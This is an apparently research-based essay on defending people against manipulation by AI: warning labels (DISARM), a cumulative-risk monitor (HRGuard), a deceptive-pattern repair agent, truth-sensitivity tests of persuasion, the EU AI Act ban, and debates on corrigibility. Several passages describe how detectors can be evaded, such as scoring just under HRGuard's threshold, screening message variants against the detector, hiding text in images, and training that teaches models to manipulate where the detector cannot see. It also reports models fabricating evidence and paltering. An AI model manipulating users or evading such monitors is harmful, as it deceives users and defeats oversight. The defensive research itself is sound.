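Doubt in one's environment, one of the two cues associated with successful persuasion, made up a larger share of the honest model's few cues than of the steered models' cues. Honest advisers need this cue too, because they sometimes have to tell people that a source is unreliable, as a defender does when it warns a user about a chatbot.

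### Warnings with correct labels

The study of DISARM, the chat interface that names manipulative tactics, shows how much a defender could achieve if its labels were right. Smith and colleagues recruited 488 Americans who wanted advice from an AI on everyday topics. Each talked to an agent with a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The agent could use 17 tactics, which DISARM grouped into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on the replies that used a tactic.

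Without DISARM, participants moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the agent was promoting. With it they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. They also trusted the agent's intentions less and considered its advice more biased. But only 4.6% of their messages challenged the agent's motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance. Most participants carried on a fairly normal conversation, so the warnings seem to have worked mainly by changing how they read the advice.

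The labels came from the manipulating agent. Before each reply, it had to write down which tactic and hidden incentive it was about to use, if any, and DISARM displayed this plan. No real manipulator would provide such a plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to label replies from the text alone. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies and reached a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. (Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11, so they gave up on that approach.

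It is also unclear how much the labels contributed. The general notice may account for much of the effect, and no group received the notice without labels, or with labels on the wrong replies. No participant used DISARM with an honest assistant. The warden experiment did include honest assistants, and its warnings made their advice less successful too.

### Following a pattern over several turns

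A list of techniques can also support a monitor that adds up evidence over a conversation. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) describes such a monitor for a different problem, in which a user asks an AI assistant for help manipulating someone else, such as a partner. Its list includes deception, coercion, isolation and financial grooming (winning someone's trust in order to take their money). The tests use 1,000 synthetic conversations with five user messages each. The user is an attacker in half of them and a possible victim seeking advice in the other half.

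A language model labels each turn, and HRGuard converts the labels into a risk score, r. Financial grooming adds 5 points, for example, and isolating someone from her friends adds 3, while a safe refusal subtracts 4. HRGuard also keeps a running total, c, which fades over time:

cₜ = max(0, 0.85 × cₜ₋₁ + rₜ)

HRGuard stops the conversation if a single turn scores at least 5, if the total reaches 6, or if it finds certain severe labels or combinations of labels. Suppose a user asks for help with isolating his girlfriend three times in a row, and nothing else adds to the score. Each request scores 3, which is too low to stop the conversation by itself, but the total goes from 3 to 5.55 to 7.72, so HRGuard stops it at the third request. A total like this is closer to what a monitor of the ethics talk would need than a separate verdict on each message.

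In the main results, which were labelled by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini, eight unprotected AI models helped the attacker in an average of 79% of the attackers' conversations. When HRGuard checked both the user's requests and the assistant's replies, GPT-4o-mini labelled none of the conversations as containing harmful help. Checking requests alone hardly reduced harmful help from one of the eight models, and checking replies alone did not reduce it at all for another. Three general-purpose safety filters let through much more harm than HRGuard did on the models where Tan and colleagues compared them.

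These results depend heavily on who does the labelling. Tan and colleagues also asked two people whether the assistant had given harmful help in 160 items, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.52. Labels from other language models varied widely. GPT-4o-mini labelled 41% of all unprotected conversations, attackers' and victims' together, as containing harmful help, while a model from the Qwen family labelled about 9% of largely the same conversations that way. By both models' labels, HRGuard reduced harmful help, but a small Llama model gave several of the protected versions worse scores than the unprotected ones.

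In the main test, HRGuard also had the advantage of being told whether each user was an attacker or a victim. When Tan and colleagues withheld this information for two of the models, HRGuard wrongly blocked 7.6% and 5.2% of the victims' conversations. A woman who asks what it means that her boyfriend wants her to keep secrets uses many of the same words as a man who asks how to make secrecy seem normal.

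### Tricks in a web page

Lists work better where the techniques are standardised. Deceptive patterns are web designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a cookie banner that makes tracking easy to accept and hard to refuse. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAgent, which stands between the user and a website. It looks for seven types of pattern that threaten privacy and repairs the page before the user sees it. Its detector combines an AI model that can read both text and images with a knowledge base validated by experts.

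DPAgent's detector reached a micro F1 of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. F1 combines the share of the detector's reports that are correct with the share of real patterns that it finds. DPAgent then repaired 89.7% of the patterns it had correctly detected. A web page is easier to check than a conversation, because a defender can inspect the buttons and see whether refusing takes more clicks than accepting. The defender can often fix the page too, by giving both choices equal prominence, without deciding what the user ought to want. Arguments about a bypass have no layout that a defender could correct in this way.

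### Persuasion by facts

All eight cues describe ways of pressuring someone or undermining her trust, but the most effective persuasion by AI may need none of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a large set of experiments. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, persuasive power came mainly from how rich in facts the model's responses were, rather than from the model's size or how closely it tailored its messages to the individual. Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* the same year from experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland.

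El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion by its use of relevant facts. A detector that checks for manipulative techniques would therefore let through the most persuasive messages, which rely on such facts, and this would often be correct.

But a message full of claims can resemble rational persuasion even when the claims are false. In the later experiments against champion debaters, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers this case because it counts misrepresentation as manipulation. A list of cues would mostly miss it, since an invented statistic about road deaths need not contain guilt, urgency or a promise. The defender would have to check facts as well as techniques, and do so as fast as an AI can produce claims.

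The claims may also be true but one-sided. The flip cards in the DeepMind experiment were like this, because the researchers had picked arguments for one side. The cards still led 31% of the policy participants who had started on the other side to switch. The study used the cards as the baseline for measuring the model's influence, which was reasonable for its purpose, since newspaper columns are often one-sided too. But this meant the study didn't count the influence most like the campaign assistant's as manipulation.

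### Senders who adapt

A list of manipulation techniques becomes less useful once senders know about it. Without a detector, a sender chooses the message that moves the user furthest in the sender's direction. If a detector blocks or flags every message that reaches a threshold score, the sender chooses the most persuasive message that scores below it. The user's protection is the difference in persuasive effect between these two messages, so the detector hardly protects her if a low-scoring message persuades almost as well.

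The DeepMind results suggest that, on policy, a sender who stopped telling the model to use cues would have won over 46% of opponents instead of 49%. The loss would have been greater in health, so a list may protect people better against pushy supplement sellers than against political campaigns.

A sender can evade a detector without knowing which techniques it looks for, by writing a hundred versions of a message, running them past a copy of the detector and keeping those that pass. Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector finds a cue, but still rewards it for sales, the model may learn to sell in ways the detector doesn't recognise. The detector then finds less manipulation, even though the model manipulates as much as before.

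A manipulator could respond similarly to a fixed threshold by staying just below it. Under HRGuard's formula, a label worth 3 points in every fifth turn would never raise the total above about 5.4, and the limit is 6. The formula alone wouldn't flag this pattern, but the model that assigns the labels might detect it because it also receives the earlier turns. Tan and colleagues reworded half of their conversations to test sensitivity to phrasing, but they say this isn't a general test against people trying to evade the system.

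Attackers can also target the detector instead of the user. Shi and colleagues describe a cookie banner that looks normal to a person, but whose image file contains the invisible text "all cookies are strictly necessary", a false claim that an AI takes in when it reads the file. They found that similarly altered images, which look unchanged to people, made an AI detector perform worse. DPAgent includes a component trained to filter out such images.

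Defenders can update their lists of techniques, as spam filters do, but spam filters learn from millions of people who recognise junk mail and report it. Successful manipulation produces few reports because the people it works on often don't notice it, as most participants in AI Watchdog didn't. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong goes further and argues that no list of methods can be complete.

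A list of manipulative techniques can still help even if senders adapt to it. If it forces fundraisers to stop using shame and sellers to stop using false deadlines, people receive fewer of those messages, even if the senders find other techniques. Whether that is progress depends on what they switch to. A charity that replaces guilt trips with accurate reports of its work has become more honest, but one that replaces them with carefully selected reports may only have become harder to catch.

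### The six cases

A list of techniques works best on the guilt trip. The fundraiser tells the woman that she should be ashamed, which closely fits the definition of an appeal to guilt, and an advisor could say so without knowing whether she ought to give. The medicine claim fits the definition of a false promise, but a detector can recognise this only if it has information that the capsules don't work. A detector that checks only the wording can't distinguish the claim from true advice about a real medicine.

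The written definition also gives a sensible result for the smoking warning. The figures are accurate and the lung is real, so the health service hasn't exaggerated the danger, and the warning doesn't count as manipulation. A language model probably wouldn't apply the definition so carefully, given how the DeepMind judge did on hard cases. A detector that has learned to associate frightening pictures with manipulation would probably flag the warning by mistake.

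The eager teacher would trigger few of the eight cues, though a crude detector might flag her for telling her pupil that he has made a mistake, because this makes him doubt his own perception. Her praise is more likely to be mistaken for manipulation under other lists. AI Watchdog and DISARM both include flattery, and a short message can't show whether the pupil has earned the compliment.

Checking for the listed techniques would not catch the campaign assistant's selective use of facts. The assistant gives six true statements in a neutral tone, and the only fault in its answer is that it omits a finding. A defender has to look for that finding elsewhere, and practice at recognising techniques will not help it do so.

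The ethics talk is nearly as hard, because none of the table's eight lines covers warm conversation or respectable arguments. If the companion argued that the student's diet harms animals, a detector might flag an appeal to guilt, because the argument implies that she has been doing something wrong. But it would also flag an honest philosophy tutor who made the same argument, and it would still not detect that someone chose the companion's conclusion three weeks earlier.

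## Judging influence by its effects

A defender can also judge a message by its effect on the recipient rather than by its wording. It could check how far the person's opinion moved, whether the new opinion is more accurate, and whether the change leads to harm. Each of these checks requires something to compare the result with.

### Comparison with doing nothing

Some of the change after a message might have happened anyway, so a better baseline than the person's earlier belief is what she would have believed or valued if the AI had done nothing:

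effect = belief after the AI acts − belief if the AI had done nothing

Researchers can estimate the last quantity from a separate group, as in Tarsney's test, but a defender would have to predict it for its own user.

The eager teacher looks worst if we judge influence only by how much it changes beliefs. Her lesson might raise her pupil's probability that there is no largest prime from 0.5 to 0.99, while the campaign's assistant moves the voter from 0.5 to 0.6 on the merits of the bypass. A limit on changes of belief would block the lesson and allow the campaign. A limit on changes of values looks more promising, because the lesson barely changes what the pupil cares about.

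Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, tried this in 2024. He was looking for a formula for a corrigible AI, meaning one that people can correct and shut down. Simplified, his score for an AI's behaviour was

score = increase in the person's power × similarity of her values

The similarity compares the values she would likely have after the AI acts with those she would likely have if it did nothing. It ranges from 1 (no difference) to 0 (no overlap). An action that gave her twice as much extra power but halved the similarity would therefore score no better. Harms has since abandoned the formula because of a separate flaw in how it measured power.

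Harms presented the penalty on changed values as a stopgap. He admitted that it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would approve of on reflection, even through something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes objected that the stopgap was even worse than Harms thought, because plain facts can also change what a person wants.

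Harms replied that he meant terminal values, the things someone cares about for their own sake, not plans. The AI may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, though he still had no good idea how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he works on.

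The distinction gives mixed results on the six cases. The medicine claim changes the man's plan but not his desire for healthy blood pressure, so a test of terminal values would miss the clearest manipulation of the six. The test would flag the ethics talk, but also an honest seminar that changed the student's mind about animals. And if she always cared about suffering and learns that pigs suffer more than she thought, it is hard to say whether her values have changed or only her beliefs about pigs.

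For a defender, the do-nothing baseline has a worse fault. Suppose that without the defender, the companion would have converted the student to its operator's view. Her converted values are then the baseline, so a defender that protected her would count as changing her values. At the extreme, the rule could lead the defender to keep the companion out and convert her itself. Harms agreed that his measure had this problem. He suggested comparing her values only with what they would be if the AI froze briefly, say for a minute. An AI could then build its user a defence when she asked for one, because her values would be about the same a minute later either way. But a companion that converts her over three weeks might also change her values very little in any one minute, so a monitor using this comparison to judge the companion would have to add up the changes.

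Another suggestion to Harms was to allow the AI an ordinary amount of influence for each task. If someone asked to be taught philosophy, the AI could cause the changes of mind that philosophy lessons usually produce, but would avoid unusually large ones. Harms liked the idea but worried about how an AI would use such an allowance. It might let a propagandist use it up in exchange for resources. An allowance also can't distinguish the companion from an honest tutor if both change the student's mind by the usual amount.

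### Measuring shifts in preferences

Such measurements are simpler to try on recommender systems, which only choose which items to show. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting, before a recommender is switched on, how it would change its users' preferences. A model is trained on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. It learns to infer preferences from the choices and to predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

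The predicted change then needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues list some "safe shifts" they trust, and treat large departures from these as suspect. One candidate is no change from the person's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" change, ideally how her preferences would change if she could see and absorb all the available content. Nobody can observe such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user whose recommender picks items at random.

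They measure the distance from a safe shift by scoring the user's chosen items twice, once by the preferences she has acquired and once by those she would have had under the safe shift. If she now loves posts she would otherwise have found worthless, the distance is large. The table gives average total scores from their simulation. Higher scores mean the user values the items more.

| Recommender | By her preferences at the time | By her initial preferences | By her "natural" preferences |
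|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks engagement now | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Seeks long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Seeks long-term engagement, with safe shifts counted | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement achieved the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the items it chose had slightly negative value. When training also rewarded the system for choosing items that users would value under the two safe shifts, engagement fell by about 30%, but the scores under those shifts rose well above those of either ordinary recommender. The ranking was the same when the researchers used the learned model of users instead of the simulation's true rules.

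All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing their preferences. The method also needs an accurate enough rule for how preferences lead to choices, and real preferences depend on beliefs about much more than the available posts. For a chatbot, even the baseline is unclear, because random replies would not provide companionship. The method also penalizes any change the designers forgot to list as safe, including good ones.

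A deeper difficulty is that influence can change whether a person thinks its effects are good. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and would score the first showing at −100, but that showing would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. Over ten showings, the scores he gives at the time add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so an AI that maximised their total would convert him.

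An AI that used only Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and give the example of a therapy chatbot that encourages a client's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when the chatbot learned his preferences. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the AI may do nothing.

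Carroll and colleagues also point out that a change people would welcome can produce the same numbers. Suppose a girl hates her first violin lesson and loves all the later ones. Her scores could be the same as Bob's, yet most people would be glad that someone made her go. A measure of how far her preferences moved can't distinguish her case from Bob's, so whoever uses it also has to judge the value of violin lessons and conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory that settles such cases.

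### Does persuasion track the truth?

Accuracy is a more natural standard for beliefs than distance, because it would let the teacher change her pupil's beliefs as much as the truth requires. When the defender can look up the answer, as with the capsules, it can check whether the message brought the user closer to it. Often the defender can't look it up, or can't do so in time, but it may still be able to find out how strongly being persuaded by this speaker indicates that a claim is true.

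A truth-sensitivity test compares how often the same persuader succeeds with true claims and with false ones:

ratio = success rate with true claims / success rate with false claims

Suppose a chatbot convinces 45% of people when it argues for true claims and 15% when it argues for false ones, so it convinces three times as many people when the claim is true. If a user thought a claim was as likely to be true as false, and the chatbot then convinces her, she should put the probability that it is true at 75%. If she began at 10%, because most claims of that kind are false, she should end at only 25%. Remaining unconvinced is also evidence, since the chatbot fails to convince 55% of people when the claim is true and 85% when it is false. A user who began at 50% and remains unconvinced should therefore go down to about 39%.

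Suppose instead that the chatbot convinces 45% of people of true claims and 42% of false ones. The ratio is 1.07, so being convinced should raise her confidence in the claim only from 50% to 52%. She may feel she has heard a strong case, but she would have been almost as likely to feel that way if the claim were false. An advisor could tell her this without knowing whether the claim is true.

Carlsmith discusses a similar test, under which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, but this one gives a number instead of a yes or no. It measures how much the listener's belief depends on whether the claim is true, not whether the speaker is honest. Patients might believe their doctor equally often whether what she told them was true or false, which would give a ratio of 1, and still do well to trust her because she chooses to tell them only true things. A defender that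 treated a low ratio as proof of manipulation would raise false alarms about trusted experts like her. It makes more sense to treat a low ratio as a reason to check the claim elsewhere or find out how the speaker chose it.

### One model arguing both sides

The closest experiments to this test come from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of the 3,996 American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then was randomly assigned to talk with a model that argued for it or one that argued against it. A fact-check with live web access rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the models that argued against them usually argued for the correct conclusion. The table shows participants' average shift toward the model's position, in points out of 100.

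| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The first two rows look like the case of 45% against 42%, but they show average movements rather than success rates, so they don't give a ratio that a user could apply directly. The shares of people who moved a long way come closer to giving one. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The ratio is about 2.3 to 1, so a large change of mind was better evidence than a small one. The experiments also can't fully separate truth from direction, because arguing against a theory that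 someone finds half-plausible means contradicting her. A better test would include more conspiracy theories that turned out to be true.

Participants could not have told from their own impressions that they were being misled. They rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they learned more from them. They also found the AI that promoted the theories more collaborative. People who trusted AI more at the outset changed their beliefs more, whether the AI argued for the theories or against them.

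One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. On average in the first study, the correction left participants 5.8 points less confident than when they started. An advisor might find it harder to achieve this, because the researchers had also told these participants that the AI had misled them, and an advisor would first have to persuade its user of that.

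The third row of the table shows that an instruction can change how sensitive a model is to the truth. GPT-4o lost about two thirds of its power to promote the theories when it was told to use accurate arguments, but hardly any of its power to debunk them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it made little effort to do so and often ended up arguing against it. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support it, and participants' belief fell by 14 points on average. So a defender can't use a single score for each company's model, because GPT-4o's sensitivity to the truth varied greatly with the operator's instructions, which the defender usually can't see.

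When GPT-4o was told to stick to true claims and went along with its assignment to promote a conspiracy theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard model. It selected suggestive facts and left out their context. Costello and colleagues call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering." In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points. A defender that checked each sentence would have found little wrong with many of these conversations, or with the campaign's six facts. A defender that checks the resulting belief has a better chance of catching such cases, but only if it knows which conclusion is right.

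### When nobody has the answers

The truth-sensitivity test needs a set of claims already sorted into true and false, but no agreed set exists for what people owe to animals. If researchers sorted the claims by majority view, the test would score a reformer who changed people's minds as making them less accurate. When most people accepted slavery, for example, it would have scored arguments against slavery as leading people to false beliefs.

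Testing the companion on factual questions instead would help only a little. Even if it convinced people of true claims about pig biology far more often than false ones, that wouldn't show whether its moral arguments were good.

Part of the test still works without an answer key. Researchers could have the companion argue opposite moral conclusions to two similar groups of students. If it convinced 45% of one group that eating meat is wrong and 42% of the other that eating meat is fine, a student could learn almost nothing from being convinced, since both conclusions can't be right. If it convinced 45% of one group and 15% of the other, the result would be ambiguous. The more successful conclusion might be true, the students might already have leaned that way, or the arguments for the other might have been unfamiliar. So the comparison can show that a persuader's success is no guide to a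 moral question, but it can't show that success is a good guide.

### Harm and the European ban

Lawmakers have preferred to look for harm, which lets them act against the worst cases without deciding what everyone ought to believe. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems when three conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
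- The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The result causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes Parliament's draft of June 2023, which already had this structure. To apply the second condition, someone has to estimate what the person would have decided without the technique, which is a baseline much like doing nothing.

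In February 2025 the European Commission published guidance on the bans, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, notes that the guidelines are not binding. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if a distortion of behaviour goes beyond "lawful persuasion". Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that lawful persuasion is transparent and respects individual autonomy.

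Transparency is close to the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, and autonomy is close to the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. The guidelines therefore use two criteria that philosophers have had trouble making exact, but they depend on them less, because they don't ban a doubtful technique that does no significant harm.

Privacy World also reads the guidelines as requiring that the provider or the operator intend the harm, which might allow manipulation for the user's benefit. This intent requirement is doubtful, because the article refers to the objective "or" the effect of distorting behaviour, and to harm that is merely likely, which seems to include harm that nobody planned. On either reading, the article does not cover manipulation that causes no significant harm.

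Of the test cases, only the medicine claim clearly seems to meet all three conditions. The seller lies, the man stops taking tablets he would otherwise have taken, and untreated high blood pressure can cause serious illness. The teacher's lesson and the smoking warning are safely outside the ban, since neither does significant harm. Most versions of the guilt trip are also outside it, because a small donation is not a significant harm even if the woman resents having made it. A harm test therefore gives the same answer as most people would in the clearest cases on both sides, but gives no answer in many of the cases in between.

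### What a harm test leaves out

People can object to manipulation even when it benefits them. The martini lover whose friends secretly planted articles about calories made a better decision because of those articles, but she might still be angry to find out. A protective AI that looked only for harm would not alert her to the manipulation.

Harm can also come late or be spread across many people. Franklin and colleagues argued that a law about distorted behaviour would miss systems that change people's preferences now and their behaviour much later, and they wanted the Act to cover preferences explicitly. The student with the companion in the ethics talk, for example, may do nothing differently for three weeks. In the case of the selected facts, one vote for the bypass harms nobody measurably, but ten thousand votes obtained the same way might matter to the next town. A regulator could look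 at all the voters together, but a defender that serves one voter sees only her.

Widening the law is also difficult. Franklin and colleagues define an informed decision by four features: the person understands the matter, has accurate information, is aware of the AI's influence, and has not been manipulated. Most of these are sensible, but a defender that identified manipulation by its damage to informed decisions couldn't use the last one without circular reasoning.

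In the ethics talk, even harm is in dispute, because whether the student is worse off for giving up meat depends on the moral question the companion raised.

Finally, all these measures need a detectable effect. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attempt that seems to fail may still leave doubts, or may work on vulnerable people whom the researchers never tested. Even a very low success rate is serious when the subject is joining a terrorist group. The study therefore counts attempts instead of successes. A model is asked to persuade a simulated user on one of 600 topics, and a separate model judges whether it tried. Many leading models tried to persuade on harmful topics when asked. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics.

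The models were just as willing to argue for harmless claims, such as that light travels faster than sound, and the judge counts those attempts too. Some attempts are alarming because their topics are on a list of harmful topics that the researchers drew up beforehand. Everyone would put recruiting for terrorists on such a list, but not everyone would include a new bypass or the treatment of animals.

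## The argument that defence needs a theory of human values

Most of the criteria so far had trouble with the ethics talk, because judging it seemed to require an opinion on what people owe to animals or on what the student really values. This may be unavoidable. Armstrong (2018) argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that a powerful AI can't reliably avoid manipulating a person unless it works out that person's true values. He was responding to Paul Christiano, who hoped to make AI safe by making it corrigible, which Armstrong explains roughly as "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control". An AI that manipulates its user takes that control away.

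### The valet and the photo albums

In Armstrong's example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews in his will, and he asks his valet to bring the family photo albums. He won't have time to see every picture, so the valet could help or ruin one grandnephew's chances by choosing which pictures go on top. Armstrong calls this clearly manipulative. The valet would do better to bring a representative selection, and better still to ask what the billionaire wants to judge his grandnephews by and choose pictures relevant to that.

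Even a representative selection involves a choice. If one grandnephew appears in 200 photographs and another in 20, it isn't obvious whether the valet should show ten times as many photographs of the first. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example.

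Armstrong then makes it less clear what the billionaire wants. The billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews are kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? If the billionaire never admits it, should the valet still pick photographs of a grandnephew flattering him? What if only a manipulative conversation would bring out the truth? In another version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have done in his prime, but he underestimates his senility and has a false picture of his younger self. The valet could serve the billionaire as he is now, as he used to be, or as he thinks he used to be.

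Finally, suppose the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet can now shape the billionaire's values as well as his decision. He could emphasise administrative costs, health, animals or people close to home, or he could tell moving stories. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's vague ideas about charity, but they could lead to very different wills.

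### The argument in three steps

Armstrong's reasoning can be set out like this:

1. No list of forbidden methods is complete, because a capable AI could get the same result through a gentle and pleasant talk.
2. Whether an influence is legitimate therefore depends on where the person ends up, compared with where he ideally should.
3. People's values are vague, contradictory and changeable, so deciding where someone should end up requires a theory of his true values.

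An AI that reliably avoids manipulation therefore needs a theory of human values. *The limits of corrigibility* describes strong, long-term corrigibility as a subset of the problem of learning human values. Armstrong sees little reason to make an AI corrigible once it has solved that problem, since it could pursue those values directly. He exempts a few simple cases, and thinks the problem matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-lasting.

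Armstrong accepts that an AI could learn to avoid the obvious methods, such as tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. His first premise depends on an AI that could convince anyone of anything in an enjoyable hour, and no experiment has found one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared within months. But the DeepMind results support a weaker version of the premise, because a model told to use manipulative cues persuaded hardly any more opponents on policy questions than one given only a goal.

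### Asking the AI about its aim

Even if the first premise is true, the second doesn't follow from it. Christiano replied to Armstrong that one can judge an influence by what the AI is trying to do, as well as by its methods or results. He would say no if asked whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation was.

Christiano proposed a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it is trying to get him to believe a certain thing, the user can reply that he doesn't want this kind of influence, and the AI should change its behaviour. If it lies, it is doing something much worse than steering a conversation, and the user may catch it by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. After enough questions, the AI is either behaving well or keeping up an elaborate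 set of lies. Christiano liked the test because there is a clear difference between these two possibilities. He thought it could serve as a definition of corrigibility even if nobody usually ran it.

Armstrong considered this better than the versions of corrigibility he had seen, but said it depends heavily on the AI successfully informing the person. A manipulative valet could truthfully answer that he was trying to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Armstrong also thought the test would do little for the lesson about charities, where the AI has to work out what the billionaire prefers. He had more hope of getting AI to give accurate answers, through either training on examples or formal methods.

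Christiano's test can expose a hidden aim, but Wei Dai described an AI that has none and would pass every question while still misleading its user. It tells the user that he should probably value something he doesn't yet value, and offers to go through the arguments for and against. It is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives too much weight to some types of argument and too little to others. It also works hard to make the arguments easy to understand, which happens to make them very convincing. The user could end up with a wrong value as a result.

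Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also objected that Armstrong had considered outcomes but not motives. In Shah's view, a corrigible AI wants to help people and knows that it could be wrong about what they value. He thought nearly anything the valet might say about charities would be acceptable if the valet had no ulterior motive. The valet would be manipulating the billionaire if he steered him towards administrative costs to make charities easier for himself to compare, but not if he did so because he had noticed that the billionaire was very frugal. Ideally, the valet would describe all the ways the billionaire might be convinced and ask which ones he would endorse.

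Shah admitted that nobody has a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to test for bad motivation, but he expected these problems to be easier than Armstrong's. He hoped developers could find a training method that gave them high confidence, though not proof, that an AI wanted to help. Much depends on finding one, because in his example the billionaire would hear the same advice from the honest valet and the dishonest one.

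### A range of acceptable outcomes

Armstrong himself weakens the second premise. According to *The limits of corrigibility*, an AI might not need to find the one right outcome, because it could work out a range of acceptable outcomes and aim for one of them. It might also know what a person's values depend on without knowing the values themselves. Armstrong's example is an AI that has worked out that someone should value whatever is in a certain safe, but hasn't seen inside.

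Armstrong thinks these concessions change little, because the AI would still have to do almost all the work of establishing human values. This seems too pessimistic for the photo albums. A range that ruled out giving everything to the grandnephew whose pictures happened to be on top would exclude a lot of manipulation, and the valet could draw it up without knowing how the billionaire weighs kindness against flattery. Armstrong's argument is more convincing for the charities. A range that included every charity a thoughtful person might support would rule out hardly anything the valet could do, and a narrower range would require the valet to decide which of the billionaire's possible future values were the right ones.

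### Values that change along the way

Christiano's answer to the third premise is that an AI doesn't need to know where its user's values should end up. It should influence them only in the way the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than if he had reflected in the normal way. A user who has to answer a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong with or without an AI, and Christiano wasn't trying to build an AI that would prevent all moral error. The AI could still be cautious about commitments that can't be undone.

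Dai asked whether the AI should obey the user who first switched it on or the one it has been talking to ever since. Christiano chose the current user. He hoped that a roughly corrigible AI would become more corrigible over time, because its user would notice its faults and correct them. Dai pointed out that the AI can also change the user. If it has persuaded the user of something false, he will no longer see a fault to correct.

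Dai therefore worried that small errors in an AI's understanding of how its user wants to change could snowball. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation moves someone's values by one unit along some scale. After 100 conversations, she will typically be about √100 = 10 units from where she started if the direction is random each time, but 100 units away if it is always the same. Armstrong thought that partial safeguards could at best turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk, as in the first case. But an honest AI with a fixed bias in its moral reasoning would behave more like the second case, even though it has no goal for her values. If it checks each change against the values she holds at the time, she may approve of all 100.

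Dai also doubted that people have clear wishes about how their values should change. If a user has only a vague idea, the AI has to fill in the rest, and the result will depend largely on what that AI tends to do in such cases. The billionaire who asks the valet to educate him about charities, for example, can't say what kind of education would be fair, because that is part of what he hopes to learn.

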